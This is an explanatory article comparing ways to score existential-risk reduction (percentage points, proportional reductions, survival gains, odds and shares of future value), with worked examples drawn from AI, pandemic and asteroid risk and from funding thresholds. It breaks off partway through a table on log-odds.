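# Measuring catastrophe prevention: percentage points of risk, proportional reduction, or fraction of the future's value

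## What the three measures are

Catastrophe prevention is work that lowers the chance of human extinction or another disaster that would ruin the long-term future. It includes research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, precautions against engineered pandemics, and asteroid tracking. Such work can almost never rule out a catastrophe, only make one less likely, so comparing two projects requires a way to score a change in probability. Some authors count the percentage points of risk that a project removes, others the proportion of the risk that it removes, and others the share of the long-term future's value that it can be expected to secure. These measures can rank the same projects differently.

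### The catastrophe and the stakes

The usual definition of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically destroy that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Besides extinction, Bostrom listed three kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, which he defined as productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismal and irreparable. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and then lose them permanently. Bostrom called a future that avoids all four an "OK outcome".

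Philosophers still disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found the notion not completely clear and asked, among other things, whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value. For scoring projects, it is enough to define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the long-term future could have had. A non-extinction catastrophe is a disaster that people or their successors survive but that may lower the value of everything after it. Only the worst of these would also be existential.

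Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that has a 10% chance of paying £1,000 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of £100. The same arithmetic applies to the future of civilisation, but the hard part is putting a number on how good each outcome would be.

### Three ways to score one project

Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that all other sources together have an independent 5% chance of causing one. A project lowers the AI risk from 20% to 19% and leaves the other 5%, its background risk, unchanged. These numbers are invented but not outlandish. Bostrom described estimates of 10% to 20% for all existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question.

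The absolute risk reduction is the old probability minus the new one, in percentage points. Here it is 1 percentage point of AI risk. Percentage points differ from per cent. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation dropping from 3% to 2%, which is a fall of one percentage point, or 33.3 per cent. For very small changes, people use basis points, which are 0.01 percentage points each, or microdooms, which are one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe. One percentage point is 100 basis points, or 10,000 microdooms. Bostrom argued that removing a millionth of one percentage point of existential risk would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives, assuming at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake.

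The relative risk reduction is the share of the original risk that is removed. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is a relative reduction of 5%. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, writes the starting risk as *r* and the reduction as *f*. In this notation, a relative reduction leaves a risk of (1 − *f*)*r*, and an absolute reduction leaves *r* − *f*.

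Percentage points of risk and proportional reduction both come from clinical trials, where researchers compare how often patients die or fall ill with and without a treatment. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, notes in its handbook that a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3% have the same risk ratio, 0.75, although the first may matter a great deal to patients and the second rather little.

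The survival gain is the proportional rise in the probability of avoiding catastrophe. In the example, the chance of getting past AI goes from 80% to 81%, a proportional rise of 1.25% (1/80). So the same project removes 5% of the AI risk and raises the chance of surviving it by 1.25%. This effect is well known in trial statistics, where Cochrane warns that counting survivors instead of deaths only changes the sign of a risk difference but can substantially change a risk ratio.

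Scoring by value requires a scale. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how good one thinks things might turn out. The paper counts any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as near-zero, and defines an existential catastrophe as anything that all but guarantees such an outcome. This is stricter than defining it as the loss of "most" of the future's value, which would include a permanent loss of 90%.

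The fraction of future value depends on two quantities. Surviving, or *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, or *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected value of the future as a whole is *S* × *F*, and the fraction of future value is the amount by which a project raises this product. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates the idea with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%. Eliminating the 20% risk would raise the product from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. The running example uses the same *F*, so a future that avoids catastrophe is worth 0.1.

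### Why survival probabilities multiply

So far we have considered only the project's effect on AI risk. Its effect on total risk also depends on the 5% risk from other sources. Together with the 20% risk from AI, this makes a total risk of 24%, not the 25% you get by adding the two.

Imagine a hundred possible versions of the century. AI ruins 20 and spares 80. Since the other risks are independent of AI, they strike the spared versions at the same rate as any others, so they ruin 5% of the 80, which is 4. That leaves 76. In general, if the separate risks are *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on,

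chance of survival = (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) × …

and here 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Addition gives the wrong answer because it counts one version of the century twice, the one in which AI and something else would both have been fatal (20% of 5% is 1%). Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, explained why the product is the right thing to care about. With ordinary misfortunes it still matters, after the first, whether a second arrives. An existential catastrophe is so extreme that once one has happened it matters much less which others happen too, so the aim is to get through all of them.

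The project raises the number of versions that avoid an AI catastrophe from 80 to 81. The extra version still has a 5% chance of ending some other way, so the chance of survival rises by 0.95 percentage points, from 76% to 76.95%, rather than by a full point.

People sometimes add independent risks together, which overstates the total. Linch Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed a fund for projects that could each cut existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. A commenter on the proposal imagined a 1% risk alongside independent risks totalling 99%. The total is then 99.01%, because the chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Another reader thought the total should be 100%, which would leave no chance of survival. The error matters only when the risks are large.

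The total depends on the assumption that the risks are independent. In one of his models, Thorstad assumed for simplicity that biological and non-biological catastrophes never occur in the same century, so their risks can be added. In the example, the project would then reduce total risk from 25% to 24%, a full percentage point.

The last measure is the gain in the future's expected value, which the project raises from 0.76 × 0.1 = 0.076 to 0.7695 × 0.1 = 0.07695. The gain is 0.00095, or 0.095 percentage points of the best feasible future's value. This calculation assumes that a catastrophe leaves a future worth zero. If that future were instead worth 0.001 or −0.001, the limits of what Forethought counts as near-zero, the gain would change by only 1%.

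| Score | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction in AI risk | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| Relative reduction in AI risk | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction in total risk | 24% | 23.05% | 0.95 points |
| Relative reduction in total risk | 24% | 23.05% | about 4% |
| Survival gain | 0.76 | 0.7695 | 1.25% |
| Fraction of future value | 0.076 | 0.07695 | 0.095 points |

All six results correctly describe the same work. The survival gain is 1.25% both for AI alone and for all risks combined, because the factor of 0.95 appears in both the old and the new chance of survival and cancels. The relative reduction falls from 5% for AI alone to about 4% for all risks combined, because it is measured against a risk of 24% instead of 20%.

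### What "a 1% reduction" can mean

The claim that a project "reduces risk by 1%" is unclear about which risk is meant and what the 1% is a percentage of. If the project works only on AI, the claim can be read in at least five ways, even with the same starting numbers.

| Reading of "1%" | AI risk falls from 20% to | Total risk falls from 24% to | Points of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point off AI risk | 19% | 23.05% | 0.95 |
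| 1% of AI risk | 19.8% | 23.81% | 0.19 |
| 1 point off total risk | 18.95% | 23% | 1 |
| 1% of total risk | 19.75% | 23.76% | 0.24 |
| 1% survival gain | 19.2% | 23.24% | 0.76 |

The largest of these is more than five times the smallest. The gap widens as the starting risk shrinks. If the AI risk is 2%, a reduction of one percentage point halves it, while a 1% proportional reduction lowers it by 0.02 percentage points.

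There is also no settled convention for which kind of reduction a percentage refers to. Thorstad held that people typically mean a relative reduction, so that a 20% reduction takes a risk from 10% to 8%. Sometimes they mean an absolute one, which takes it from 30% to 10%. The "0.01%" in the name of Zhang's fund is absolute, as a reader learned by asking whether it meant 0.01 percentage points. Another commenter remarked that a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is a much better buy than a relative reduction of 0.01%. At a total risk of 24%, it is about four times as large.

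Even authors who carefully distinguish absolute from proportional reductions can confuse them. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a forum repost of Thorstad's blog version of his argument, gave a fall from 20% to 18% as an example of a 10% *absolute* reduction. A reader pointed out that the example should have been a fall from 20% to 10%, and Thorstad agreed. The post also restates Bostrom's millionth of one percentage point as a millionth of one percent.

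A comment under that post, by Dan Keys, gives the most extreme case. In it, humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of going on to last a billion. Someone then raises the first figure from 1% to 1.01%. How large this improvement seems depends almost entirely on the unit. It adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of lasting a thousand years and a millionth of a percentage point to the chance of lasting a billion, but in both cases the survival gain is 1%.

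The choice of measure also affects priorities. Forethought compared work on survival with work on the quality of the future, taking *S* as 80% and *F* as 10%. Adding one percentage point to *F* does 8 times as much good as adding one point to *S*. Removing 1% of the shortfall in *F* does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the existential risk. The second ratio is larger because 1% of the shortfall in *F* is 0.9 points, while 1% of the risk is only 0.2 points. The best use of the next pound also depends on what each step costs.

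The measures part on five questions:

- Should a project's score change when some unrelated danger in the same century grows or shrinks?
- How much is it worth to get through this century if later centuries carry risks of their own?
- How should a score treat a disaster that people survive but that leaves the future worse?
- Should work that improves the future without making survival any likelier count on the same scale?
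- Can anyone estimate the numbers that each measure needs, and will the people who use the result understand it?

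## The case for counting percentage points

A reduction in percentage points is a change in the probability of a catastrophe, so multiplying it by what the catastrophe would destroy gives the reduction's expected value. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, reducing the risk by one point saves 80 million lives in expectation, and reducing it by 0.01 points saves 800,000. The starting risk doesn't affect the result, so a fall from 20% to 19% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 2% to 1%. But a relative reduction of 5% saves 80 million expected lives if the risk is 20% and only 8 million if it is 2%.

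### Multiplying and adding

The multiplication is safest when the stakes are people alive today. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* points out that applying it to the long-term future requires a further assumption, that a cut in near-term extinction risk raises the expected value of the whole future by the same share. That holds only if the work makes an astronomically valuable future more likely, and getting humanity through the next few decades might not be enough to do that.

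Where the assumption does hold, percentage points let funders agree on how to rank projects even if they disagree about how many people will live in the future. One funder may expect 10<sup>20</sup> future people and another 10<sup>40</sup>, so they will disagree about how many lives a project saves. But each funder multiplies every project's points by their own fixed estimate, so both rank the projects identically, provided they count risk over the same period.

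Small reductions from different projects can also be added with very little error. In the earlier example, the project that lowers the AI risk from 20% to 19% raises the chance of survival by 0.95 points. A second project that lowers the other risks from 5% to 4% would, on its own, raise it by 0.8 points. The sum is 1.75 points, and the true effect of doing both is 1.76. If each project instead lowered its risk by only 0.01 points, the error would be a hundredth of a microdoom.

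Adding two projects' percentage points counts the same reduction twice if both would have stopped the same catastrophe. Zhang, whose *.01% Fund* would have relied on such estimates, conceded that it might end up paying for projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths". But the mistake is easy to catch in percentage points, because all the projects together cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with.

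### What a basis point costs

Dividing a project's cost by the percentage points of risk it removes gives a price that lets a funder compare otherwise unrelated projects. In November 2021, Zhang proposed prices for reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million, or about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding the work itself but favoured research and seed money. Far above $10 billion, he was against funding it.

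Zhang extrapolated these figures roughly from one intervention, which he declined to identify. People had recently gone from rejecting it to favouring it without much new evidence, and he inferred a price from that change of mind. He then raised the price because he might have been too optimistic about the intervention and because he expected more money to become available.

Even a rough price per basis point can rule out some spending. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. At Zhang's prices, removing all of it would be worth $1 million to $10 million. Ord put the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, so removing all of it would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion. These ceilings leave out reasons for working on either problem other than existential risk.

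The *.01% Fund* was meant to use these prices in grantmaking. It would have given seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million to projects that could, if everything went well, meet its target of reducing risk at a full cost of $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points. Successful projects would then have sought the rest of their funding from larger funders. Zhang hoped that a numerical target would make applicants more ambitious and train grantmakers to judge quantitative models. He did not intend the fund mainly for AI, because he thought people understood too little about which AI strategies would work, so the target would not be much use there. Six months after publishing the proposal, he had no real plans to carry it out.

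In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his prices were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". He now suspected that reducing risk cost more than he had said, and he worried that other people would build on his numbers until they looked like a consensus. This happened to some extent. SoGive, which advises donors, collected answers from the discussion Zhang had started and from a later one. The answers for a one-off reduction of 0.01 percentage points ranged from $25 million to $330 trillion. The medians of the low, central and high answers were $100 million, $1 billion and $5.17 billion. SoGive tentatively adopted the central median, about £750 million, as its standard for recommending charities.

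Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) separates three of them. The first is what preventing a catastrophe is worth, given a value for each life or year of life. The second is what you would pay if you valued those lives at the going rate for saving a life through global health charities, roughly $5,000. The third is how cheaply the best available projects reduce the risk. The paper compares this to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone who could get them no other way, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so nobody should pay $6,000. For choosing among projects that reduce existential risk, the relevant price is that of the next available project.

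| Price per 0.01 points | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | All the money of existential-risk funders, divided by all the risk (NunoSempere) |
| $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Cost of AI safety research, divided by the risk it may have removed (NunoSempere) |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Zhang's bar for grants |
| $1 billion | Median of the central answers (SoGive) |
| $3 billion | The largest effort humanity could plausibly mount, divided by a 100% risk (NunoSempere) |
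| $3.5 billion | 7 billion people at $5,000 a life |
| $20 billion | The grantmaker Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved |

The first row is an estimate for funders who hold $3 billion to $15 billion and face a risk of 7% to 30%. If spending all of the money brought the risk to zero, they would pay about $5.4 million per basis point on average. NunoSempere treated this as an ambitious target and thought anything that cheap deserved enthusiastic funding. The $3 billion figure is an upper limit, based on 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to take a risk from 100% to zero. A project that costs more per basis point is probably hopeless.

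NunoSempere also quoted default settings from a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk, and converted them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. The conversion looks wrong. If the 0.6% is in percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

Prices based on budgets also go out of date. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, put spending on AI safety at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and predicted that billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon become available. If the money available doubles and the risk stays the same, the price in the first row of the table doubles too. Funders who still used a bar set in 2021 would then reject work they can now afford.

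### Microdooms and careers

A basis point is far too large a unit for what one person does, which is why people measure careers in microdooms. A simple model from 2023 estimates how many microdooms one more AI safety worker removes. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a workforce of that size would take 20 percentage points off existential risk. It also assumes logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of the workforce removes the same number of points. With *n* workers, the reduction is

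*R*(*n*) = 0.2 × ln *n* / ln 100,000

and the effect of one more worker is the slope of this curve, 0.2 / (*n* × ln 100,000). Since ln 100,000 is about 11.5, a field of 350 gives 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or just under 50 in a million. The published result was 49 microdooms. If each microdoom saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, the extra career saves about 400,000 lives in expectation.

The field has grown since then. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used a September 2025 count of about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in related work such as policy. Replacing 350 with 1,100 in the formula lowers the result to about 16 microdooms. Technical staff numbers were rising by about 21% a year, and if the whole field grew at that rate for one more year, the result would fall to 13. At Zhang's prices, 16 microdooms are worth $16 million to $160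 million.

The shape of the curve affects the estimate as much as the size of the field does. According to the formula, the first 350 workers removed about 10 of the 20 available points, and the second person to enter the field removed 1.2 points. NunoSempere assumed that the whole AI safety community had removed between 0.01 and 2 points, although SoGive suspected that the true figure was higher. The 2023 model also included a linear alternative, in which growing from 350 workers to 10,000 removes 10 points. That gives about 10 microdooms per extra worker, or 11 if the field starts at 1,100 workers. So most of the drop from 49 to 16 comes from assuming logarithmic returns. The model's creator called it extremely naive, and it is best used to see what each assumption implies.

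Hazem, a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship, started with a proportional reduction in risk and converted it to percentage points. The calculation assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort removes 5% of the AI risk, then multiplies by the risk itself, which Hazem set at 0.75% and credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%. Hazem acknowledged the error in May 2026 but left the article unchanged, endorsing it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. A 5% reduction removes 0.0375 percentage points if the risk is 0.75% and 1.25 points, about 33 times as much, if the risk is 25%.

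A project's effect in percentage points can also be negative. Commenting on Hazem's estimate, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the hard part of working on AI is making sure one's effect is positive at all. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. Percentage points can account for this, since a project that adds a microdoom of risk cancels one that removes a microdoom. But a model in which every extra worker reduces the risk leaves out the possibility of harm.

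### Points in government cost-benefit analysis

Governments have long put a value on small absolute reductions in the risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 0.01 percentage points. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Officials call this sum the value of a statistical life, and $11.8 million was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021.

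In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which differs from an existential catastrophe because humanity might recover. They proposed a package of measures for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that figure plausible, they asked readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them.

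With a world population below 9 billion, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

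About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefit exceeds its cost even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley thought 0.5 percentage points was a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, they put the benefit at more than 20 times the cost.

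They had a political reason for leaving out the far future. Many voters do not accept that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. A government that did accept this would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and would soon lose voters' support. Multiplying the percentage-point reduction in risk by the number of citizens alive today does not depend on that view or require those sacrifices.

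On the conservative assumptions, the benefit is about $65 billion per basis point, 65 times the top of Zhang's range. The two figures concern different catastrophes and, by NunoSempere's distinction, measure different things. Shulman and Thornley calculated what a reduction is worth to a country of 330 million people, while Zhang was deciding how to spend a limited philanthropic budget. A government might reasonably fund work that a philanthropist should turn down because something cheaper is available.

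Counting only present lives gives some projects low scores. A refuge that would help a few survivors rebuild civilisation saves hardly anyone alive today, even if it greatly improves humanity's long-term prospects. Shulman and Thornley suggested that governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

### Do points exaggerate?

In the version of his blog argument that he and Eevee posted, Thorstad objects to absolute figures in general. He says they overstate by a factor of 1/*r*, where *r* is the starting risk, because an absolute reduction is equivalent to a relative reduction from a risk of 100%.

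A "1% reduction" in a 20% risk of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation if it means one percentage point, but only 16 million if it means 1% of the risk. Using the first figure when the second meaning is intended overstates the benefit fivefold. The overstatement is a factor of 1/*r*, where *r* is the risk, so for a risk of one in a thousand it would be 1,000. Thorstad called absolute figures only "a bit nonstandard" and noted that for people who think existential risk is high, the overstatement is at most about tenfold.

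Saying "percentage points" prevents the exaggeration, and a consistent relative calculation gives the same answer as an absolute one. Thorstad observed that Bostrom's argument needed absolute reductions, because the benefit of a relative reduction would have to be multiplied by *r*.

Better labelling does not, however, remove another factor of 1/*r*. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes a model in which every century carries the same risk *r* and every century that people reach is worth the same amount, *v*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the starting risk. One percentage point is a fraction 0.01/*r* of the risk, so it is worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*, which is a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20% and half a century's value if it is 2%. The point is worth more in the safer world because people who survive this century can expect a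 longer future. So points from different starting risks are worth the same only if the stakes are the same, as when only the 8 billion people alive now are counted.

A separate complaint is that percentage points don't show how hard a reduction was to achieve. A one-point reduction halves a 2% risk but removes only a fiftieth of a 50% risk. Thorstad thought Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point made what would be a drastic fall in every century's risk look small. SoGive met the same problem when it imagined a future of up to 800,000 years with a constant risk per century. Cutting the chance of catastrophe over the whole period by one basis point would mean lowering the risk in each century from one in six to about 11 in 10,000. SoGive wondered whether such a hard task deserved a higher or lower price.

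If the price of a percentage point is meant to reflect what the reduction is worth, it should not depend on how hard the point is to achieve. The people who would have died gain as much from an easy point as from a hard one. A hard point will usually cost more, so a funder who divides cost by points has already taken difficulty into account.

This answer works only if a project would deliver the points claimed for it. A funder usually has to decide before anyone knows what the project will achieve, and can't tell from "0.2 points" alone whether the claim is modest or absurd. Shulman and Thornley calculated the benefit of their pandemic measures in points, but used a proportion to judge whether it was feasible. They argued that the measures could lower the annual risk of another pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 by 0.2 points. Such pandemics have struck about once a century, they reasoned,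 so the annual risk is about 1%, and 0.2 points is a fifth of it, which "seems easily achievable".

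## The case for counting proportions

Shulman and Thornley checked that a reduction of 0.2 percentage points was feasible by converting it to a fifth of the pandemic risk. A proportion suits that check because it measures how much of a problem a project solves. But there are at least four possible proportions. In the table, *r* is the risk that a project aims to reduce, *R* is the total risk from all sources, and *S* is the overall chance of survival, 1 − *R*. A prime (′) marks the value after the project. The results are for the earlier example, in which AI risk falls from 20% to 19% and the risk from other sources is 5%.

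| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI risk removed | (*r* − *r*′) / *r* | 5% |
| Share of total risk removed | (*R* − *R*′) / *R* | about 4% |
| Survival gain | (*S*′ − *S*) / *S* | 1.25% |
| Rise in the odds of survival | [*S*′/(1 − *S*′)] ÷ [*S*/(1 − *S*)] − 1 | 5.4% |

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. A 76% chance means odds of 76 to 24, or about 3.17 to 1, and the project raises them to about 3.34 to 1.

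A funder with one fixed estimate of total risk will rank projects in the same order by percentage points of total risk removed, share of total risk removed, survival gain or odds, because all four scores rise as the remaining risk falls. Only the share of a named risk removed can change the order, because it measures each project against the risk it targets, and those risks can differ in size. The other proportions are useful mainly because people who disagree about one number can still agree on the score.

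### Halving a large risk and a small one

Halving a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, and halving a 2% risk removes one. The argument for scoring both equally is that they may be about equally hard to achieve. If equal effort instead removed equal numbers of points, the effort that cut the larger risk from 20% to 18% would eliminate the smaller one, and few problems are that easy to eliminate.

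Another reason to expect equal proportions is that nobody knows how hard these problems are. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) models research under this kind of ignorance. In a simple model of this type, a problem is as likely to need between 100 and 200 person-years of work as between 1,000 and 2,000. Each doubling of effort then has the same chance of solving it. If a solution would remove the whole risk, each doubling removes the same share of the risk on average, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%.

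Cotton-Barratt's version of the scale, neglectedness and tractability framework also counts the proportion of a problem solved. Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, use this framework to compare problems. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines the three factors so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

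- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar buys.

Suppose that people spend $500 million a year on a 20% risk and $10 million a year on a 2% risk, and that doubling either budget for a year would remove 10% of the risk. The two problems are equally tractable. Doubling the larger budget removes 2 percentage points of risk for $500 million, or $2.5 million per basis point. Doubling the smaller one removes 0.2 points for $10 million, or $500,000 per basis point. Reducing the smaller risk costs less per basis point because it is a tenth of the size but receives a fiftieth of the money. So halving each risk could take the same number of doublings but cost different amounts.

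Equal tractability is only a first guess. The post on tractability ranges argues that it is a very strong claim to say one cause is 100 times as tractable as another. For that to be true, the first cause must be unusually tractable, returns must be far from logarithmic, or there must be no feasible plan for tackling the second. But even much smaller differences can make assuming equal tractability a large mistake. If the 2% risk were 20 times as tractable as the 20% risk, equal budgets would remove twice as many percentage points from the smaller risk as from the larger one.

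The percentage of a problem solved can also mislead when the benefit arrives all at once. *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines and cold fusion as examples. A half-finished vaccine protects nobody, and a half-finished method for controlling advanced AI might not help much either. Measuring progress by probability partly solves this. If nobody knows how much work the vaccine needs, more work raises the chance of finishing it and so lowers the risk.

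*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about rough calculations with the framework, warns against assuming that doubling investment will solve a substantial part of any problem. People who want to improve the allocation of resources in space, for example, may be able to work on only a few small parts of the problem today, so extra work may make almost no difference. A claim that a project will achieve a large relative reduction therefore needs evidence about that project rather than a general rule about doublings.

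### Layers of defence

Proportions have a firmer mathematical basis when a threat must get through several defences. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divided these defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. If *c* is the chance that a threat gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience, the chance of extinction is

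*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of getting past prevention, then a 50% chance of getting past response, then a 20% chance of getting past resilience. The extinction risk is the product of these chances, 1%. The table gives the new risk after one layer improves.

| Layer | Chance of getting through | Extinction risk if that chance halves | Extinction risk if it falls by 5 points |
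|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Response | 50% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Resilience | 20% | 0.5% | 0.75% |

Halving the chance that any one of the three layers fails halves the extinction risk. Cutting that chance by five percentage points reduces the risk five times as much at prevention as at response, because the effect depends on how weak the other two layers are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommended comparing relative changes and asking which layer's chance of failure people can halve most often.

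The weakest layer is not always the best one to strengthen. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, it will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, and there may be little anyone can do by then to limit the damage. Lowering *g* from nearly 100% to 50% could be prohibitively hard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on detecting and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food supplies in case one hits. Where all three layers have a decent chance of stopping a threat, they recommend splitting a large budget among them, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. A small budget may be spent before it is worth moving to another layer.

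The formula leaves out interactions between layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave the example of traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment that would make the disease survivable. The restrictions lower *g* but raise *e*, so their value depends on how they change the product of the two.

This argument supports comparing proportions within a single risk, where doing so doesn't conflict with counting percentage points. In the example, halving any one of *c*, *g* or *e* removes half of the extinction risk, which is half a percentage point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly left open how to divide money between different risks.

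Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, asked whether halving one risk is worth as much as halving another. If survival has a fixed value, halving a 50% risk is worth 50 times as much as halving a 1% risk. But if these are annual risks that a project halves permanently, halving the 1% risk is worth more.

### Disagreement about other risks

Forecasters can disagree about how high the total risk is but agree about where most of it comes from. Suppose one forecaster puts AI risk at 20% and other risks at 5%, and another thinks both figures are ten times too high. If they agree that a project would remove 5% of the AI risk, they will also agree that it would remove about 4% of the total risk. But they would estimate the reduction in total risk at 0.95 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively.

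Measuring the share of total risk removed also prevents a project from scoring highly for eliminating a tiny risk. Eliminating Ord's one-in-a-million asteroid risk reduces asteroid risk by 100%, but if total risk is 24%, it removes only about three millionths of the total.

The survival gain is more useful when people disagree about dangers that a project does not touch. A commenter on the *.01% Fund* proposal made this point with the earlier example of a 1% risk alongside independent risks totalling 99%, and compared it with a 1% risk on its own. In both cases a project eliminates the 1% risk:

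| Other risks | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Basis points gained | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100 | about 1% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1% | 1 | about 1% |

The survival gain is the same in both cases because, as in the AI example, the chance of surviving the other risks cancels out. If the project costs $5 billion, a grantmaker who believes there are no other risks will calculate a price of $50 million per basis point, well within Zhang's limit. One who believes other risks total 99% will calculate $5 billion per basis point, far above the limit. They could agree on everything about the project and still make opposite decisions because of their views on, say, AI. The commenter therefore thought survival gains were compatible with a wider range of views.

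Zhang found the argument reasonable but had not decided which measure he preferred. He had chosen absolute basis points partly for simplicity and partly to make comparison with funders such as Open Philanthropy easier.

Proportional gains in the chance of survival also multiply exactly when projects work on independent risks. Lowering AI risk from 20% to 19% multiplies the chance of survival by 81/80, and lowering the other risks from 5% to 4% multiplies it by 96/95. Doing both multiplies it by both factors, a gain of about 2.3%. Adding their separate effects in percentage points gave a slightly wrong total.

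The value of a 1% proportional gain in the chance of survival still depends on how large the other risks are. If they total 99%, then in 99 of every 100 cases where a project prevents one catastrophe, another happens anyway. The project therefore saves only a hundredth as many worlds as it would if there were no other risks. This matters a great deal to a funder who could spend the money on treating malaria instead, but not to one choosing only among projects that raise the chance of survival, because the same factor applies to all of those projects.

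### Doubling the odds

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring work on AI risk by its effect on humanity's log-odds of survival. He thought survival so unlikely that even a project that doubled the chance might leave it at 0% after rounding. He wanted people to have a goal they could still make progress towards, which he called dying with more dignity. The unit is a bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one:

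log-odds = log<sub>2</sub>(*S* / (1 − *S*))

A 10% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, or about an 18% chance (2 in 11). From a different starting chance, the same doubling can change the chance of survival by a very different amount.

| Chance of survival | After doubling the odds | Points gained | Survival gain | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
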